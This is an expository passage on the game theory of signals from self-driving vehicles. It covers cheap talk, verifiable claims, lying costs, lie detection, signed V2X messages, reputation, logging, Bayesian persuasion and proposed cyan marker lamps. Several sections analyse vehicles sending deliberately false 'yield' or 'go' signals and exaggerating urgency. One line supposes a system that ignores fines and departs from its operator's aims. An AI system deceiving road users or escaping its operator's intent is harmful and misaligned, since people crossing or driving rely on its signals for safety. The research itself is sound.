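A vehicle that always yields makes no progress in this model if pedestrians keep coming. One that plays the game optimally sometimes refuses to yield, and in a very small share of encounters it hits someone. That small chance persuades other pedestrians to wait. In the overview *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical, and note that the equations work equally well with milder penalties used more often. They mention horns and water jets as possible penalties, but study vehicles that come uncomfortably close.

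The experimental support is mixed. When volunteers played the game on a board, or walked it out in a safe space, they cared more about saving time than about avoiding a "collision", so those results tell us little about traffic. In virtual reality, with a car approaching, they put avoiding the collision first. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) came closer to real traffic by using a physical vehicle in a controlled setting, and found that pedestrians' tendency to yield followed the S-shaped curve the model predicts.

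Camara and Fox also provide formulas for the distances at which announcing an intention matters. A taxi 2 metres wide, travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, needs about 12 metres to stop. A pedestrian who takes a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres per second can clear its path without the taxi braking if it is more than about 24 metres away. Between those distances, only the taxi can prevent a collision. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone, and it is where she most needs to know whether the taxi will stop. Closer than 12 metres, the taxi cannot stop in time, so "I am going" no longer announces an intention.

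### Well-meant false signals at left turns

In the cases so far, a taxi that was going to drive on has had no reason to make anyone believe it was stopping. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) describe cases in which it might. They studied a human driver turning left across the path of a self-driving car that is going straight and has an external display. They ask whether the car should ever show a false intention for the benefit of both.

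The study used 484 encounters between a left-turning vehicle and one going straight, taken from 90 minutes of aerial video of a Shanghai intersection. Each driver could go or yield. In the model, a driver's payoff from each outcome depended on the vehicle's acceleration and, where the other vehicle went first, on the acceleration needed to avoid a collision. The weights were estimated to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The model fitted best, with 83.3% accuracy, when the vehicle going straight moved first.

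They added a signalling stage to this. The self-driving car works out which outcome would give the highest combined payoff, shows either "I want to proceed first" or "I want to yield", and then acts. The other driver believes the display and chooses whatever looks best.

In 47 encounters, the model predicted an outcome that was not the best for the pair, and honestly announcing the better one raised the average combined payoff from 2.67 to 4.39. The turning driver gained and the other driver lost in 21 of these encounters. The turning driver lost in 22, and both gained in the remaining four.

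False signals could improve safety in 40 of the 484 encounters, or 8.3%. In 28, the self-driving car planned to go first but displayed that it would yield. The model predicted that the turning driver would give way either way, but would brake harder to pass behind the self-driving car if they believed it was slowing and would arrive later. This left more time between the two cars. In the other 12, the self-driving car planned to yield but displayed that it would go first, and the turning driver sped up and cleared the intersection sooner.

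Liu and colleagues measured safety by the time between one vehicle passing the point of conflict and the other reaching it. Among encounters where this was under 3 seconds, deception raised the average from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the self-driving car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 when it went second. Two simulated encounters showed larger gains, of 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, but these followed from how the researchers set the deceived driver to respond, for example by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 1.5.

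They then put 24 licensed drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual-reality simulator. Each made the left turn with no display, with an always truthful display, and with one that followed the model and so might deceive. Among the half who did not know about possible deception, the average time between the vehicles was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with the truthful one and 3.40 with the possibly deceptive one.

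Most of the benefit thus came from having a display at all. The further 0.13 seconds is an average over twelve drivers. For six of them, the time rose from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the deceptive one. Given the group averages, the time for the other six must have fallen from about 3.6 seconds to 3.2, so deception seems to have left half of the drivers with less margin.

The researchers had warned the other twelve drivers that the display might show something false. These drivers rated their trust at about 5 out of 10, compared with 8 in the unwarned group, and the rating depended far more on the warning than on whether the display could actually deceive. Their distrust made them cautious, so they took longer to get through the intersection, and they were slower with either display than with none. They were no less safe, and with the truthful display they left more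 time between the vehicles than the unwarned drivers did.

### What the left-turn model assumes

The driver in this model believes every signal, including false ones the car sends because the driver will believe them. This is not an equilibrium, for the same reason that exact reports of planned braking were not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say the effects would need further study if such deception became widely known. Results from their warned group suggest that a fleet that sent false signals in 8% of its encounters could also slow down people who met its honest signals.

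The false signals also work only because the turning driver can choose how hard to brake after deciding to wait. If the driver could only go or wait, a believed "I want to yield" would lead them either to turn, which is worse for the car, or to wait as before. The car benefits from a wider margin than the driver would leave, so it exaggerates to get one, which is again the Crawford-Sobel problem.

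A false "I want to yield" is also the worst message to get wrong. It relies on the model's prediction that the driver will wait even after reading that the other car is giving way. The model misjudged about one encounter in six overall. At that rate, it would be wrong in about five of the 28, and some of those drivers would turn in front of a car that had just offered to let them through. The car's motion would also contradict its display. Duffy and Feltovich's *Words, Deeds and Lies* found in a laboratory experiment that giving people several signals improved outcomes when the signals agreed and worsened them when they conflicted.

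Finally, the model assumes that the sender gives the other driver's payoff the same weight as its own. A system designed mainly to keep its operator on schedule could show the same arrow, and the driver turning left could not tell which kind of system was showing it. Liu and colleagues present the work as exploratory and do not recommend the practice. They advise against controversial strategies while the public is still getting used to self-driving cars.

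## How far the messages really are unverifiable

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 limit depends on the assumptions that sending a message does not directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check the message. Many of a self-driving vehicle's messages can be checked. A pedestrian who reads "stopping" on a taxi's roof display soon sees whether the taxi stops, and a following car can compare the speed it receives by radio with its own radar reading. Other messages, such as how sure the system is that it has understood the scene, come close to pure cheap talk.

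### When someone can check each message

A road user who can check a message before acting does not need to trust it, as when the driver behind can measure the taxi's speed before choosing a gap. A later check cannot undo a collision. It affects the message only if a discovered lie has bad consequences for the sender and the objective used to choose messages takes those consequences into account.

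| Message | When someone can check it | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and position, by radio | At once, by a car with the taxi in view | Provable claims |
| "I am stopping" | Within seconds | Costly lies |
| Hazard out of sight | Within seconds or minutes, by whoever gets there | Lies that are sometimes caught |
| "Automated mode is on", "I have seen you" | After the event, from the vehicle's logs | Costly lies, if anyone audits the logs |
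| Urgency, confidence, reasons | Hardly ever | Cheap talk |

Whether a message can be verified in time can depend on what the listener does. A pedestrian can check "I am stopping" before acting on it by waiting on the kerb until the taxi has slowed, though this delays her by a few seconds. Advice is neither true nor false, but it often comes with a factual claim. When a Zoox vehicle asks bystanders to stand back because it is about to move, they find out almost immediately whether that claim was true.

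A system's stated confidence is hard to check in a single case. If the system reports that it is 90% sure the road is clear and the road is blocked, the report may still have been honest. An auditor with ten thousand such reports could check whether the road was clear in about nine thousand of them. This would expose a system that routinely overstates its confidence, but it would not help a person reading one report at a crossing.

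### Claims the vehicle can prove

At about the same time as Crawford and Sobel were writing, Grossman (1981) studied provable claims in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In his example, a monopolist sells closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because a buyer could prove the lie afterwards and return the box. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, so every seller does best by stating the true number.

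Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found the same pattern with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman would hide only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

Suppose the taxi could transmit sensor data that proved its urgency. The driver behind knows that the system is biased toward getting extra room, so treats any vague claim as the lowest urgency consistent with it. If a taxi with urgency 0.7 proved only "at least 0.5", the driver would assume 0.5, so the taxi proves 0.7. The taxi therefore discloses its urgency fully at any bias, including biases above 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing. The conflict of interest even helps, because the driver knows to suspect exaggeration rather than understatement.

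Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect any withholding, but in traffic a driver often cannot. Suppose the bias is 0.30, one taxi in ten has a broken transmitter, and the driver cannot tell which. A silent taxi may then have low urgency or a broken transmitter. The driver's best response to silence is 0.24, or a gap of 22 metres, so taxis with an urgency below 0.24 all stay silent to get a larger gap than they would by disclosing it. Taxis above 0.24 still prove their urgency if their transmitters work. Disclosure is far from full, but the driver's typical error is 6.9 metres, less than half the 14.4 metres under cheap talk at this bias.

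Few of the taxi's messages are provable in this sense. A driver with a clear view of the taxi can verify its speed and position, but gains little from being told them. A message about planned braking is more useful, but nobody can verify it in advance.

Grossman has a second argument, which covers facts that are too hard to verify. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car was built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. A taxi firm could similarly promise to compensate anyone its vehicle hits after displaying "stopping". This would probably make the display more credible, but Grossman's result does not carry over because it assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, whereas the chance of a collision also depends on how carefully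 the pedestrian crosses. The result also requires a warranty that fully compensates the buyer, and no payment can fully compensate someone for a serious injury.

### Braking as evidence and as a costly signal

A taxi that slows early shortens its stopping distance, from about 12 metres at 10 metres per second to about 4 metres at 5 metres per second. A pedestrian who sees it doing 5 metres per second at a distance of 15 metres has good evidence that it can stop, without having to trust anyone.

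A pedestrian who sees a self-driving taxi braking has no proof that it will stop. If it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, it could still reach her in under two seconds. Its braking is a costly signal of what it will do, meaning that the taxi loses more by sending the signal when it is false. A taxi that slows from 10 to 5 metres per second at a moderate 2.5 metres per second squared, and then speeds up again at the same rate, arrives a second later than if it had kept its speed. A taxi that is going to give way loses little by slowing early, and may save time if she sets off sooner.

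The opposite bluff also has a drawback for the taxi. In the second crossing example, where hesitation was short, a taxi that was going to yield did better if the pedestrian thought it was going first. To give that impression, it has to keep its speed up. From 25 metres away, it could stop by braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. If it waits until it is 10 metres away, it has to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which throws its passengers forward and leaves little margin for error.

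Switching on a lamp doesn't change the car's stopping distance, and it uses the same electricity whether the message is true or false. This supports the critics who think pedestrians should rely on the car's motion, at least for messages about yielding. A display can still help by giving the message before the car begins to slow, and pedestrians can then check it against the car's later braking.

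### When lying costs something

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied messages that lie between cheap talk and proof. The sender can claim anything, but pays more the further the claim is from the truth. The cost might come from the effort of faking evidence, from a random audit with a penalty, or from a dislike of lying. In the standard case, the sender's loss becomes

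(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

where m is the claimed value and k sets how much lying costs. When k is zero, this is Crawford and Sobel's model.

In the equilibria that Kartik concentrates on, senders with low values exaggerate, but the receiver can still work out their values exactly. A driver expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, so a taxi that told the plain truth would get less room than its situation warrants. Kartik compares this to students who pay for an education that teaches them nothing because employers would otherwise think less of them.

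The amount of exaggeration has to make pretence unattractive. A taxi that passes for one with slightly more urgency gains in proportion to b, and pays in proportion to k times its current exaggeration times the rate at which claims rise. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

rate at which claims rise with urgency = b / (k × exaggeration)

Exaggeration starts at zero for the least urgent taxi and climbs towards b/k as urgency rises. Claims therefore rise faster than urgency and reach the top of the scale before it does. All taxis more urgent than the first to reach the top have to make the same highest claim.

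With a bias of 0.30 again and k equal to 1, a taxi loses as much from overstating its urgency by some amount as from a gap that is wrong by the same amount. A taxi with an urgency of 0.20 claims 0.43, and the driver correctly leaves a gap of 0.20. The driver continues to leave the correct gap up to an urgency of about 0.60. Every taxi above that claims 1, and the driver leaves 0.80. The driver's typical error falls from 14.4 metres to 3.7 metres.

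The messages convey less when the cost of lying, k, is lower. At this bias, k must exceed 0.05 for them to convey anything. They can't reveal everything at any finite k, because the scale has an upper limit. Kartik and colleagues had shown earlier that full revelation is possible on a scale with no upper limit, however small the cost.

Credulous listeners can have a similar effect. If some drivers believe every report literally, a system that does best with 15 extra metres has a reason not to ask for 40, because those drivers would give it 40. The system loses only by exaggerating too much, not by lying as such.

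For a lamp or a display, the most realistic source of a lying cost is an audit. If an auditor examines one message in a thousand and the penalty is a thousand times the squared exaggeration, the expected cost is the same as with k equal to 1. But a regulator would fine the operator, while the system chooses the messages, so the fine affects them only if the operator changes the system's training in response or its engineers had included the penalty from the start. If a system departs from its operator's aims by ignoring fines, its messages would still be cheap talk.

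### Lies that are sometimes caught

In another group of models, the receiver sometimes discovers that a claim is false before acting on it, and lying carries no added penalty. Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019) shows that full honesty can be an equilibrium when the receiver detects a false claim with a fixed probability p, even if p is less than one half.

The threat comes from how the driver responds to a caught lie. Suppose the bias is 0.20 and the driver's car catches one false report in five. The driver leaves exactly as much room as each report asks for unless the car flags it. After a flagged report of 0.5 or more, the driver leaves no extra room (0), and after a flagged report below 0.5, the most room possible (1). A taxi with an urgency of 0.2 wants 0.4. If it is honest, it gets 0.2, for a squared loss of 0.04. If it claims 0.5, it gets 0.5 four times in five and 0 the other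 time, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16, which is also 0.04. Claiming 0.4 is worse than honesty because the taxi gets 1 if it is caught. No other taxi gains by lying either, so the driver learns each taxi's true urgency.

This arrangement fails if detection is too good. With p at 0.9, a taxi with urgency 0.8 would report just under 0.5 in order to be caught, because the driver would then leave 1, which is exactly the system's ideal. Balbuzanov finds that this kind of problem arises generally when senders can make only precise claims. Full honesty is then possible only at p = 1 and in some middle range, so a better detector can leave the receiver worse off. If senders can also make vague claims, full honesty is possible at every sufficiently high p.

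The result is elegant but hard to apply to a road. Few drivers would leave a 60-metre gap because a taxi had lied about needing a small one. The model also assumes that the detector never flags a true report. Real detectors sometimes do, and if everyone is honest in equilibrium, every flag is a mistake. A driver who understood this would ignore the flags, which would remove the threat that kept everyone honest.

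Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) studied a sender who always wants the highest response it can get. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe the resulting equilibrium, in which senders with low values lie and claim high ones, and everyone else tells the truth. Senders with middle values could also pass for high, but they don't risk lying because the receiver would assume that a caught liar had one of the lowest values.

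Suppose taxis value every extra metre equally and the driver catches half of all lies.

- Taxis with an urgency below 0.4 claim something above 0.6. If caught, they get 0.2.
- Taxis between 0.4 and 0.6 tell the truth and get exactly what they need.
- Taxis above 0.6 also tell the truth, but the driver can't distinguish them from uncaught liars and leaves 0.6.

A taxi at 0.4 gets 0.4 by telling the truth and an average of 0.4 by lying, so the boundary holds. The driver's typical error falls from 14.4 metres to about 12.1. This equilibrium seems more believable than full honesty because lies occur in it, which gives the driver a reason to take a flag seriously even if a few flags are false.

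In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver decides whether to make the effort to check a message. A driver might check by looking away from the road to study the taxi. If nobody ever lied, nobody would check, and lying would start again, so some lying has to continue. In the best equilibrium for the receiver, the information from checking is worth no more than the effort it takes, so the receiver benefits only because checking deters lies.

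They also compare a check that shows only whether the claim was false with one that shows the true value. If both cost the same, the less informative check serves the receiver better. A driver who discovers the taxi's real urgency will leave the right amount of room for it, so the taxi loses nothing by exaggerating. A driver who knows only that the taxi lied will assume the worst about its urgency, which punishes the lie. Their model assumes that the sender wants as much as possible in every state, which overstates the conflict on most roads. The point about punishment still matters for engineers, because a radar that measures the truth protects the driver who has it without making anyone else's messages more honest.

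Detection can also fail to help because the sender adapts to it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) analyses a sender who commits to a messaging rule beforehand. When the chance of detection is small, the sender lies more often to make up for it, and neither party is better or worse off.

### What a signed radio message proves

V2X messages usually carry a digital signature. The vehicle's hardware holds a secret key, and an authority issues a certificate that lets receivers check signatures made with that key. The check fails if someone without a valid key sends or alters a message.

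A valid signature shows who sent the message and that it arrived unchanged, but not that it is true. A taxi with a badly calibrated sensor will sign a report of an obstacle that isn't there, and a system that exaggerates its urgency will sign the exaggeration. Signatures let the driver behind safely assume that the sender is a real taxi with known incentives, which is the starting assumption of the Crawford-Sobel model.

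The receiving vehicle can test a message's content with a plausibility check, which compares the report with what its own sensors detect. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CATS*, built a system around such checks for vehicles that share what they perceive. The receiver votes for the sender if its sensors confirm the report, votes against the sender if they contradict it, and doesn't vote if it can't see the place in question. A central authority collects the votes and classes each vehicle as trusted, untrusted or banned, and the other vehicles ignore data from any sender that isn't trusted.

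False votes could do as much damage as false reports, so the authority limits how often one vehicle can vote against others. A vehicle can lose trust quickly but is banned only after negative votes in separate periods. Other vehicles keep checking what an untrusted vehicle sends, so it can regain trust.

In simulations of traffic in two cities, CATS reduced the number of bad messages that got through by a factor of 230 on average compared with other approaches, but it also blocked 4.2 times as many good ones. Both figures are relative to other methods, so they do not show what share of honest reports CATS rejects. That share matters because a blocked warning about a real obstacle can be worse than a false alarm.

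Reports are hardest to check when they are most valuable. A driver needs a warning about ice beyond a bend because the car's own sensors cannot detect it, so the car cannot test the warning either. CATS deals with this indirectly by letting other vehicles that can see the area vote on the sender's reports. Comparing several reports of the same hazard also helps, within the limits that apply to any set of biased senders.

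Plausibility checks also catch some lies more easily than others. They can expose a car that doesn't exist. But they have to tolerate ordinary measurement error, so they will pass a slightly exaggerated report of how slippery the road is, and they can't test a statement of urgency because they have nothing to compare it with. A precise report is easier to test than a vague one. *Lie Detection*, a game-theoretic study of how investigators question suspects, starts from the observation that truthful people offer details that others can verify, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. A system that reports ice 40 metres ahead in the left lane gives other vehicles something to check, whereas "hazard ahead" would fit almost anything. In cheap talk, precision adds nothing to a message's credibility, but it can add a good deal once someone can check the details.

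### How repetition can make honesty pay

A sender that expects further encounters has more to lose from a lie. Suppose a system reports its urgency honestly and drivers believe it. Their response always differs from the system's ideal by b, so the system loses b² in each encounter and can gain at most b² from one lie. If drivers learned of the lie and ignored the system's messages from then on, its expected loss per encounter would rise by 1/12, the variance that honest reports had removed.

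Let q be the probability that the lie comes to light, and N the number of later encounters it would affect, with distant ones counting for less. The lie does not pay if

b² < qN/12, or N > 12b²/q

At a bias of 0.30, the right-hand side is 1.08/q. If every lie is detected (q = 1), two later encounters are enough to keep the system honest, even though its messages would convey nothing in a single encounter. If one lie in a hundred is detected (q = 0.01), it takes about 108 later encounters.

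*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines repeated relationships in which one party is unsure of the other's motives. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which can make long-term arrangements work without a binding contract. But a sender with hostile motives may behave like a friend for a long time and then exploit its reputation to deceive the other party.

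Under the inequality, that could happen if the gain from one lie is unusually large, for instance because a false report would shift the blame for a collision. It could also happen if N is small because the firm is about to leave the city. A long record of accurate messages about following distances is therefore weak evidence about what a system would report when much more is at stake.

Concern for reputation can also make an honest sender lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but whom the decision maker suspects of bias. The adviser may then avoid giving true advice that a biased adviser would also have given. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. On the road, a taxi whose aims matched those of the driver behind it might understate its urgency to avoid looking like the taxis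 that always ask for more room. That would be more dangerous than exaggeration, because the driver would leave too little room when the taxi was about to brake hard. In Morris's repeated version, the adviser values reputation only because it wants its future advice to influence decisions, so good intentions alone do not remove the problem.

### Who remembers the lie

A pedestrian may never meet the same taxi again, or recognise it if she does, so N, the number of later encounters in which she could react to its behaviour, is close to zero. Repetition then does nothing to make the taxi's messages credible. But thousands of taxis may run the same software under the same name. If each taxi in a fleet of 2,000 meets 100 road users a day, there are 200,000 encounters a day in which people could react to what one of the taxis did the day before.

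The calculation for a single lie is too optimistic about such a fleet. Software that lies in one situation will tend to lie whenever that situation comes up, so the relevant comparison is between a policy of honesty and a policy of lying. Let R be the share of road users who have heard about the lies and ignore the taxis' messages. The rest still believe them. Lying loses out only if

R(b² + 1/12) > b², or R > 12b²/(1 + 12b²)

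At a bias of 0.10, honesty becomes the better policy once 11% of road users have stopped believing the taxis. At a bias of 0.30, the threshold is 52%. Word of mouth may reach one in ten people after a well-publicised incident, but it seems unlikely to reach half of a city's pedestrians, many of whom are children or visitors.

People also associate a vehicle's behaviour with the company's name, although it came from a software version that may since have been replaced. If several firms buy the same system from one supplier, a deceptive message from one firm's taxi can damage the other firms' reputations, and each firm bears only part of the harm that its own taxis' deceptive messages cause. A bad reputation costs the operator money, but it doesn't change the system's messages until engineers retrain the system.

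Radio networks can share a record of which vehicles to distrust. When the authority in CATS stops trusting a vehicle, every other vehicle that receives the update ignores that vehicle's data, so R jumps to nearly 1. People who read a vehicle's lamps and displays have no such record. Their closest substitute is a regulator or court that can find out afterwards what the vehicle displayed.

### What the records preserve

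An investigator needs a record of both the facts and the message to show that the message was false. The main recording requirements mostly cover the facts. In the United States, the federal rule on event data recorders covers data such as speed, throttle and braking in the seconds before a crash. California requires self-driving vehicles to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. That data would show whether the system had detected a pedestrian, but it would not normally include the message on a taxi's roof display, because the taxi's cameras do not usually film it.

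UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a log of when the system switches on and off and when it signals the driver to take over. A marker lamp shows whether the system is on, so an investigator could use the log to check what the lamp should have shown. The regulation's list of events to log does not include the state of any exterior display. The form on which companies report crashes to the US road-safety regulator has no specific field for this either, though a company could mention it in the written description.

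Companies probably log their software's commands to lamps and screens, since engineers need these records to find faults. A voluntary log makes lying riskier only if outsiders can obtain it and the company can't quietly stop keeping it. Even if crash rules covered displays, they would miss most false messages. If a taxi falsely shows that it is going first, a pedestrian who waits for it loses a few seconds, and no crash rule would require anyone to save the evidence.

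Signed radio messages are easier to preserve because any vehicle that receives one can store it. The signature also prevents the sender from later denying having sent it. Asavisanu and colleagues note that some existing schemes rely on officials to review these records by hand, which is so slow that a faulty vehicle can mislead many others in the meantime. Still, a driver who braked for a false report could prove exactly what the taxi had sent, while a pedestrian who stepped out because of a light on its roof would need a witness or a camera.

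## Messages whose rule is fixed in advance

The Crawford-Sobel model assumes that the sender chooses its message after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a rule beforehand. Wiring a lamp to a car's mode switch is a form of commitment, because an engineer decides when the lamp will light before the car is on the road.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out what a sender can achieve by fixing its messaging rule in advance. In their model, the sender first publishes a rule that sets how likely each message is in each situation. When a situation arises, the rule produces a message, and the receiver uses both the message and the rule to update their beliefs before acting. The sender chooses the rule to serve its own aims but can't depart from it after learning the facts.

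### A warning that is true one time in five

Suppose the probability of a hazard on a stretch of road is 0.05 on any given trip. The driver behind the taxi loses 1 by slowing down and 5 by meeting the hazard at full speed, so the driver slows only if they put the probability of a hazard at 0.20 or more. The system's payoff is always higher if the driver slows, whether or not there is a hazard.

If the system is free to choose whether to warn, its warnings convey no information, because it would send them regardless of the facts. Drivers therefore still put the probability at 0.05 and don't slow down.

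Now suppose a rule binds the system to warn in every hazard and in a share x of safe cases. A driver who sees a warning puts the probability of a hazard at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95x)

This equals 0.20 when x is 4/19, or about 21%. The system can therefore warn in every hazard and in about 21% of safe cases, and drivers will slow whenever it warns, which is on 25% of trips.

No rule can slow drivers more often. Across all trips, their beliefs must average the true rate of 0.05. If they slow on a share s of trips, and believe the probability is at least 0.20 on each of those, then 0.20s can't exceed 0.05, so s can't exceed 0.25. The rule reaches this maximum because a driver who sees no warning knows the road is safe. Any suspicion that remained without a warning would be too weak to slow anyone, and would reduce the share of trips on which warnings could slow drivers.

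| Rule | Trips on which drivers slow | Share of warnings that are true | Driver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System free to choose | 0% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Warn in every hazard and 21% of safe cases | 25% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Warn in every hazard and 5% of safe cases | 10% | 51% | 0.10 |
| Warn only in hazards | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

Committing to a rule in advance makes the system's warnings credible, but some can still be false. Under the rule that suits the system best, four warnings in five are false, yet drivers are still right to obey them. Drivers who do so never meet a hazard at full speed, but they slow down needlessly so often that they are no better off than if they had ignored every warning. How much drivers benefit depends on who writes the rule, and a road authority could require the rule in the bottom row of the table.

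Li and Chen (2026), in *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning*, found a similar trade-off for trucks that can save fuel by driving close together. An operator knows how much of the route ahead is suitable for this and commits to a rule for announcing it. In the version where each truck also has its own rough observation of the route, 52% of trucks joined under the best two-message rule, compared with 39% under full disclosure and none without any announcement. The trucks' expected gain fell from 8.7 cents each under full disclosure to 7.6 cents, because some joined when they would have done better alone. These figures assume that the trucks reach the favourable equilibrium. No announcement can rule out another equilibrium, in which nobody joins because nobody expects a partner.

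### What commitment does to the Crawford-Sobel limit

In the hazard example, the response is yes or no, and the sender always wants "yes." In the standard Crawford-Sobel case, where the driver chooses how much room to leave, a system that could commit to a rule in advance would choose to be completely honest.

As with cheap talk, the average amount of room is 0.5 whatever the rule, so the system can only use the rule to reduce the mismatch between the room it gets and the room it wants. Exact reports reduce this mismatch the most, because they bring the residual variance to zero and leave a loss of only b².

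At a bias of 0.04, fixing the message rule in advance reduces the system's loss from 0.0148 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to 0.0016. At a bias of 0.30, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the loss falls from 0.173 to 0.09. The limit on credible messages therefore comes from the system's bias combined with its freedom to choose what to say in each encounter. An operator whose taxis had the same bias would gain by removing that freedom, and the drivers behind the taxis would gain too.

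### Warnings that reach only some drivers

A sender with no selfish aim can also struggle to write a good rule. Gould and Brown (2022) modelled hazard warnings that only cars with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio receive, and showed that sending them can cause more accidents than sending none. Liu, Brown and Paarporn (2026) extended that model and corrected one of its equations in *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety*.

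Each driver in the model chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. A reckless driver loses r if there is an accident, and a careful driver loses 1 if there isn't, because the care wasted time. So drivers are reckless when they think the chance of an accident is below 1/(1 + r). Accidents become more likely as more drivers choose to be reckless. The radio network may detect an accident when one happens. Its designer has fixed in advance what share of detected accidents the network will report to equipped cars. Drivers who receive a warning know that an accident has happened, so they drive carefully.

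The problem comes from equipped drivers who see no warning, because they take the silence as a sign that an accident is less likely. Suppose r is 5, so that drivers are reckless whenever they think the chance of an accident is below 16.7%. Let that chance be 5% if everyone is careful and 25% if everyone is reckless, rising with the square root of the reckless share. Without warnings, it settles at 16.7%, since more people would be reckless if it were any lower.

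Suppose half the cars are equipped and receive a warning of every accident the network detects, which is 64% of accidents in this example. An equipped driver who sees no warning puts the chance of an accident at about 7% and drives recklessly. Unequipped drivers know only the overall chance and drive carefully. Because equipped drivers are reckless most of the time, the overall chance rises to 17.6%. It would reach 21.2% if every car were equipped and the network detected 90% of accidents.

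The correction changes how the model averages over moments with and without a warning. Suppose 80% of drivers are reckless without a warning and none are with one, and a warning is showing a fifth of the time. Gould and Brown calculated the accident chance from the average reckless share, 64%, and got 21%, although the share at any moment is either 80% or zero. Liu, Brown and Paarporn calculate the chance separately, 22.9% without a warning and 5% with one, and then average the two by how often each situation occurs, which gives 19.3%. The earlier paper's main conclusions still hold.

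They then asked what happens as more cars get the radio. The table shows the chance of an accident in their example, where r is 3.35 and everything else is as above.

| Share of detected accidents shown | 50% of cars equipped | 90% equipped | All equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| 5% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 35% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| All | 23.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

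If the network shows only a few accidents, equipping more cars makes the road slightly more dangerous, because occasional warnings make silence a little more reassuring without making many drivers careful. Liu, Brown and Paarporn proved that the best rule is always to show either every accident or none, and that under the best rule, equipping more cars never raises the chance of an accident. In their example, showing every accident becomes better than showing none when about 79% of cars have the radio.

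With these accident rates, showing everything can beat showing nothing only if r is below 3.8, which is why warnings did harm when r was 5. Real accident rates are far lower, which raises the bound. If every driver were reckless and that caused an accident on only one trip in a thousand, the bound would be close to 1,000. But a serious collision can easily be a thousand times as bad as a few seconds of delay, so realistic accident rates alone don't rule out the possibility that warnings do harm. A better reason to doubt it is that the result assumes drivers adjust very finely to the absence of a warning, which neither paper tested on real drivers.

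Keeping to a rule of silence would also take unusually firm commitment. Once the network has detected an accident, warning the equipped drivers makes them drive carefully, which makes the road safer. A designer who cared only about safety would therefore want to break the rule every time, and few people would blame the designer for doing so.

### Marker lamps as a commitment

Of the signals on self-driving vehicles, marker lamps come closest to having a published rule. Without one, an operator might prefer to hide that its vehicles are driving themselves. If pedestrians step out in front of cars that they know will brake, a self-driving taxi would save time by switching its lamp off on busy streets. Pedestrians could then infer little from an unlit lamp about whether a person or software was driving.

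The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a rule for such lamps on 23 October 2026, which would amend the federal standard for vehicle lighting. The notice was published three days later as Federal Register document 2026-21794. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), a vehicle could carry four to eight cyan lamps that shine steadily and switch on and off together. They could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody inside is expected to watch the road. NHTSA did not quantify any safety benefit and said it had too little information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles.

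The comment period ended on 25 November. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports that the agency often takes several months or more to finalize such a proposal, and that this one is meant to help police and other road users tell self-driving cars from other cars.

The draft would also stop manufacturers from adding extra cyan lamps along a car's body, Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. That would probably rule out the pulsing cyan band that Colley and colleagues tested as a yielding signal. The limit would restrict what vehicles can express, but it would protect the meaning of the colour. If cyan could also mean "I am yielding", a pedestrian would have to work out which message the car was sending.

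Because the lamps would be optional, other road users could infer little from an unlit car. If one car in ten were driving itself and half of those had lamps, about one unlit car in nineteen would be driving itself. The rule would make a lit lamp believable, but a manufacturer could still avoid revealing that a car is driving itself by leaving the lamps out of the design.

The United Nations texts have moved in the same direction. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), draft specifications dated 1 June from an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, made front and rear lamps mandatory. It required the lamps to come on automatically, only in fully automated mode, and prohibited manual switching. GTB's later draft of the same title (2026), dated 7 September, is the text of a possible new UN regulation. It keeps automatic activation but sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps.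 A tentative line adds that their use could still be banned. The draft leaves undecided which vehicles the regulation would cover, how to define day and night, and whether to allow lamps on the roof.

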